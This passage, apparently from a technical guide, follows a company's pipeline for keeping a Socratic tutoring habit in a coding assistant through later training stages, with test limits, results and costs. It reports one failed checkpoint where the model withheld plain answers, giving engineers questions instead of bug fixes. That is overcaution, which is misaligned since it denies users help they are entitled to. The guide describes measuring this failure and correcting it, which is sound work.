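| Requests for a plain answer where it withholds one | 1,000 | At most 5 per cent |
| Coding and mathematics problems solved | 3,000 | At most 3 points below the control |
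| Harmful requests it helps with, and harmless ones it refuses | 500 of each | Each at most 3 points above the control |

The first limit comes from the loss formula. The assistant shows the habit in 20 per cent of answers before character training and 80 per cent after it, and the company will accept losing a fifth of that gain. The second limit serves the same purpose as the over-refusal rate in safety training.

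A score close to a limit isn't enough to tell whether the model meets it. With 1,000 prompts, a model that truly withholds 5 per cent of the time will usually score between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, so the company tests more prompts when a result falls in that range. Around 68 per cent, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way.

For the first two tests, the company adapts the judging prompt from *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment* (2026), which covers both tutors that give away the solution and tutors that refuse a normal request. Under that prompt, an answer also fails if it has no guiding question, so the company applies this criterion only to answers to learners' questions. It places 200 of those questions inside its coding tool and reports the results separately, because *character trained models can struggle to generalise 1*, a LessWrong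 post, found that character trained on chats was much harder to detect in other formats.

### The decisions in order

The company runs the main character stage first, before coding SFT, so that later stages start with a model that shows the habit often enough for a reward to reinforce it. It skips midtraining on documents because it can write examples of the situations that matter most.

A larger model from the same family drafts 10,000 trait examples, a third of them requests for a plain answer, then revises every answer against the written description of the trait. The revision is worth its cost, because when Kutasov and colleagues left it out of their advice data, the trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of tests, compared with about 1 per cent when they included it. In its answers, the assistant also briefly explains why it is holding back, since de la Fuente and Conmy found that a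 simple formatting habit spread to new subjects far more often when the training answers included the rule behind it.

Fine-tuning on tutoring dialogues tends to make a model worse at solving problems itself (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026, *The Assistance Dilemma*), so the company also trains on general data. It has the original assistant answer 3,000 ordinary prompts and shuffles these answers into the training data from the start. They make up 23 per cent of the examples, the share that worked for Qwen3-32B. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* describes a similar share, 22 per cent, chosen by trying mixtures on a 4-billion-parameter model before training the 120-billion-parameter one. The company likewise tries half and double its own share on a small model first.

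For coding SFT, the company merges the character adapter into the weights and trains a fresh one. In de la Fuente and Conmy's tests at a low learning rate, this eroded a behaviour less than continuing to train the same adapter. The company adds 500 trait examples, using answers from the character model because it has passed its tests. Of these, 350 are learners' questions and 150 are requests for a plain answer. About 100 of the 500 use the coding tool's format. The company also finds 400 coding examples in which a learner gets a complete solution, and edits each prompt to ask for one explicitly.

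Raters in the preference stage can reasonably prefer direct answers. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), people revising mathematics problems they had written took about twice as long with Socratic help as with direct help, and rated the direct help as more practical. The company therefore corrects the reward only for learners' questions. It scores 300 pairs of answers, one with the habit and one without, and finds that answers with the habit score 0.3 lower. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, the odds formula predicts that this gap would reduce the habit's rate from 77 to 43 per cent, so the company adds 0.3 to the reward for answers that show the habit.

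Most RLVR tasks require a finished solution, which the trait allows, so the company leaves their checker unchanged. It replaces 500 of the 10,000 tasks with tutoring conversations. After each conversation, a small simulated student tries a similar problem without seeing what the tutor wrote, and the reward depends on how much the student has improved. The tutor gets the reward only if everything it said was correct and it didn't give the student the solution.

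Those two conditions come from Macina and colleagues. In a single run per version, their 4-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations without the conditions and 31 per cent with them, although the student improved about equally. Rewarding the student's progress alone would therefore not protect the habit. Their 27-billion-parameter model also stopped setting the student independent work, because the reward doesn't count benefits that come after the conversation ends.

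The pipeline ends with a short character stage, since RLVR and every later update can weaken the habit. The company uses 1,000 of the original trait examples, including some that assign independent work, and 1,000 general answers. The model generates the general answers again after RLVR, because training on its older ones would move it back towards its earlier, weaker coding. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is a precedent for this kind of last stage.

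The company still has to retest coding after this stage. In Wang and colleagues' pipeline, scores for mathematics, search and online shopping were each highest right after the stage that trained that skill, and lower by the end of the pipeline.

### A failed test and the revised plan

The table shows the company's results. The last column is the difference from the control in percentage points.

| Checkpoint | Leaves the next step to learners, per cent | Withholds plain answers, per cent | Problems solved |
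|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 20 | 1 | – |
| Character stage | 80 | 3 | −1 |
| Coding SFT, first attempt | 82 | 16 | 0 |
| Coding SFT, second attempt | 77 | 3 | 0 |
| Preference training | 75 | 2 | −1 |
| RLVR | 70 | 2 | −1 |
| Short character stage | 79 | 3 | −2 |

After the first attempt at coding SFT, the assistant withheld plain answers more than three times as often as the limit allows. A company that tested only the habit and the coding scores would have released this model.

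The judge gives a reason for each failure, as in the method Pisan (2026) developed for tuning a deployed tutor (*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*). In 121 of the 160 failures, a working programmer had described a bug and received a question instead of a fix. This happened because the replay set's 350 learners' questions were nearly all about faulty code, while its 150 requests for a plain answer were about facts, recipes and travel. The model could fit both by withholding the answer whenever someone mentioned a bug. The 5,000 coding examples didn't correct this, because most of them asked for new code.

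The company replaces the set with 250 matched pairs. Each pair presents the same bug twice, once from a student doing an exercise and once from an engineer whose website is down. The total stays at 500 examples, so the stage takes no longer. The company expects the habit to weaken a little, because an even split weakened refusals somewhat in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*.

It then writes new test prompts instead of turning the failed ones into training data. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios resembling a test lowered measured misbehaviour without improving the results of broader audits.

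On the second attempt, the habit falls to 77 per cent and withholding to 3 per cent. The failure also leads to a change in the preference stage, where the judge that awards the bonus now gets some of the matched pairs as examples so that it doesn't reward the assistant for questioning the engineer.

The company also reads the remaining failures on learners' questions, because each fix can expose a subtler problem. Pisan's tutor first leaked whole solutions, then named the exact bug, then recited too many general facts. Here, many of the failed answers name the exact bug, so the company now counts that as handing over a solution in RLVR.

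After RLVR, the habit scores 70 per cent, too close to the limit for the company to be confident that it passes. The short character stage raises the score to 79, so only 2 per cent of the original gain is lost. Coding and mathematics scores end 2 points below the control, within the limit.

### The arithmetic of cost

| Stage | What the company adds | Effect on training length |
|---|---|---|
| Character | 10,000 trait and 3,000 general examples | New stage, 30 per cent longer with the general data |
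| Coding SFT | 500 trait examples on 5,000 | 10 per cent longer |
| Preference training | A bonus on 2,000 learners' prompts | Same number of steps |
| RLVR | 500 tutoring tasks in place of others | Same number of steps, but slower ones |
| Short character stage | 1,000 trait and 1,000 general examples | New stage at every release |

The first two percentages match de la Fuente and Conmy's mixture and the replay in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. That replay raised the updates per stage from 936 to 1,032.

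Training a LoRA adapter on a 27-billion-parameter model with 2,002 examples, or 1.49 million tokens, took 98 minutes on one H100 chip, according to a model card hosted by FriendliAI. That run was about the size of the short last stage. If it was a single pass over the data, the speed was about 0.91 million tokens an hour. At that speed, with an average of 1,200 tokens per example, the company's character stage would take 17 hours on one chip, the replay in coding SFT 40 minutes and the short last stage 2.6 hours.

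Reinforcement learning also requires simulated student answers and judge verdicts. If the model has eight conversations for each of the 500 tutoring tasks, that makes 4,000 conversations. If the simulated student then attempts a problem 16 times after each one, it writes 64,000 answers. The judge checks each conversation against the two conditions, which takes 8,000 verdicts. In the preference stage, four answers to each of the 2,000 learners' prompts need another 8,000 verdicts. Fewer student attempts per conversation would reduce the number of answers to generate but make the reward noisier.

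People's time is probably harder to find than chips. Reading 500 of the 10,000 trait examples and all 500 replay examples takes 33 hours at two minutes each. Checking the tutoring tasks at one minute each takes another 8 hours. Labelling 100 answers by hand at each of six checkpoints takes 10 more, and these labels are used to check the judge. The total is about 52 hours.

Each checkpoint answers 6,000 test prompts. For each one, the company also reruns the control on the 3,000 prompts that a judge scores, since scores can shift between sessions. Six checkpoints therefore need 54,000 answers. The company could avoid most of these by testing only the finished model, but it would then have found the withholding problem three stages later, if at all.

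The failed attempt adds 7 hours of training, 9,000 test answers and 18 hours of human checking. Most of the human time goes on the new replay examples, so trying the first set on a small model would have saved time.

Suppose the company makes six releases a year, counting the first. The short last stage then takes about 16 chip-hours a year. Testing the model before and after that stage, with the control, takes 15,000 answers per release, or 90,000 a year. Labelling 100 answers from each of the two checkpoints adds 20 hours of human work a year.

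A simpler plan would drop the early character stage and the replay, and run all 13,000 examples last at every release. That would take 103 chip-hours a year instead of 34, but it would save 17 hours of checking replay examples. Both differences are too small to decide the choice. A stronger reason to prefer the combination is that a long last stage could do more damage to coding and reasoning. A company that seldom updates its model could still sensibly start with the simpler plan and add the other remedies only if the model fails a test.

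### Matching remedies to other cases

Other products will need a different selection.

| Remedy | Suits | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in midtraining | Situations the developer can't foresee or demonstrate | Millions of tokens, and rerunning every later stage after a change | The model describes the trait but doesn't show it |
| General data in the character stage | Trait examples written by another model | About 30 per cent more training | Unfinished answers, or a weaker trait |
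| Trait replay in later SFT | New data that leave the trait unused | About 10 per cent more training, and checking each example | The trait appears where it doesn't belong |
| Matching the earlier model's outputs | A character model that already passes every test | Storage, or memory for a second model | Old faults persist |
| Rewriting opposing examples | New data that contradict the trait | Finding and rewriting them | The trait still fades in a rerun |
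| Correcting the reward | Raters or checkers that mark the trait down | Judging the trait in each answer | Answers copy the wording of the trait without the behaviour |
| Trait tasks in reinforcement learning | A main reward the developer can't change | Judges, and sometimes simulated users | Gains only on prompts like the tasks |
| Short character stage at the end | Frequent updates | Retesting at every release | Coding or reasoning scores fall |
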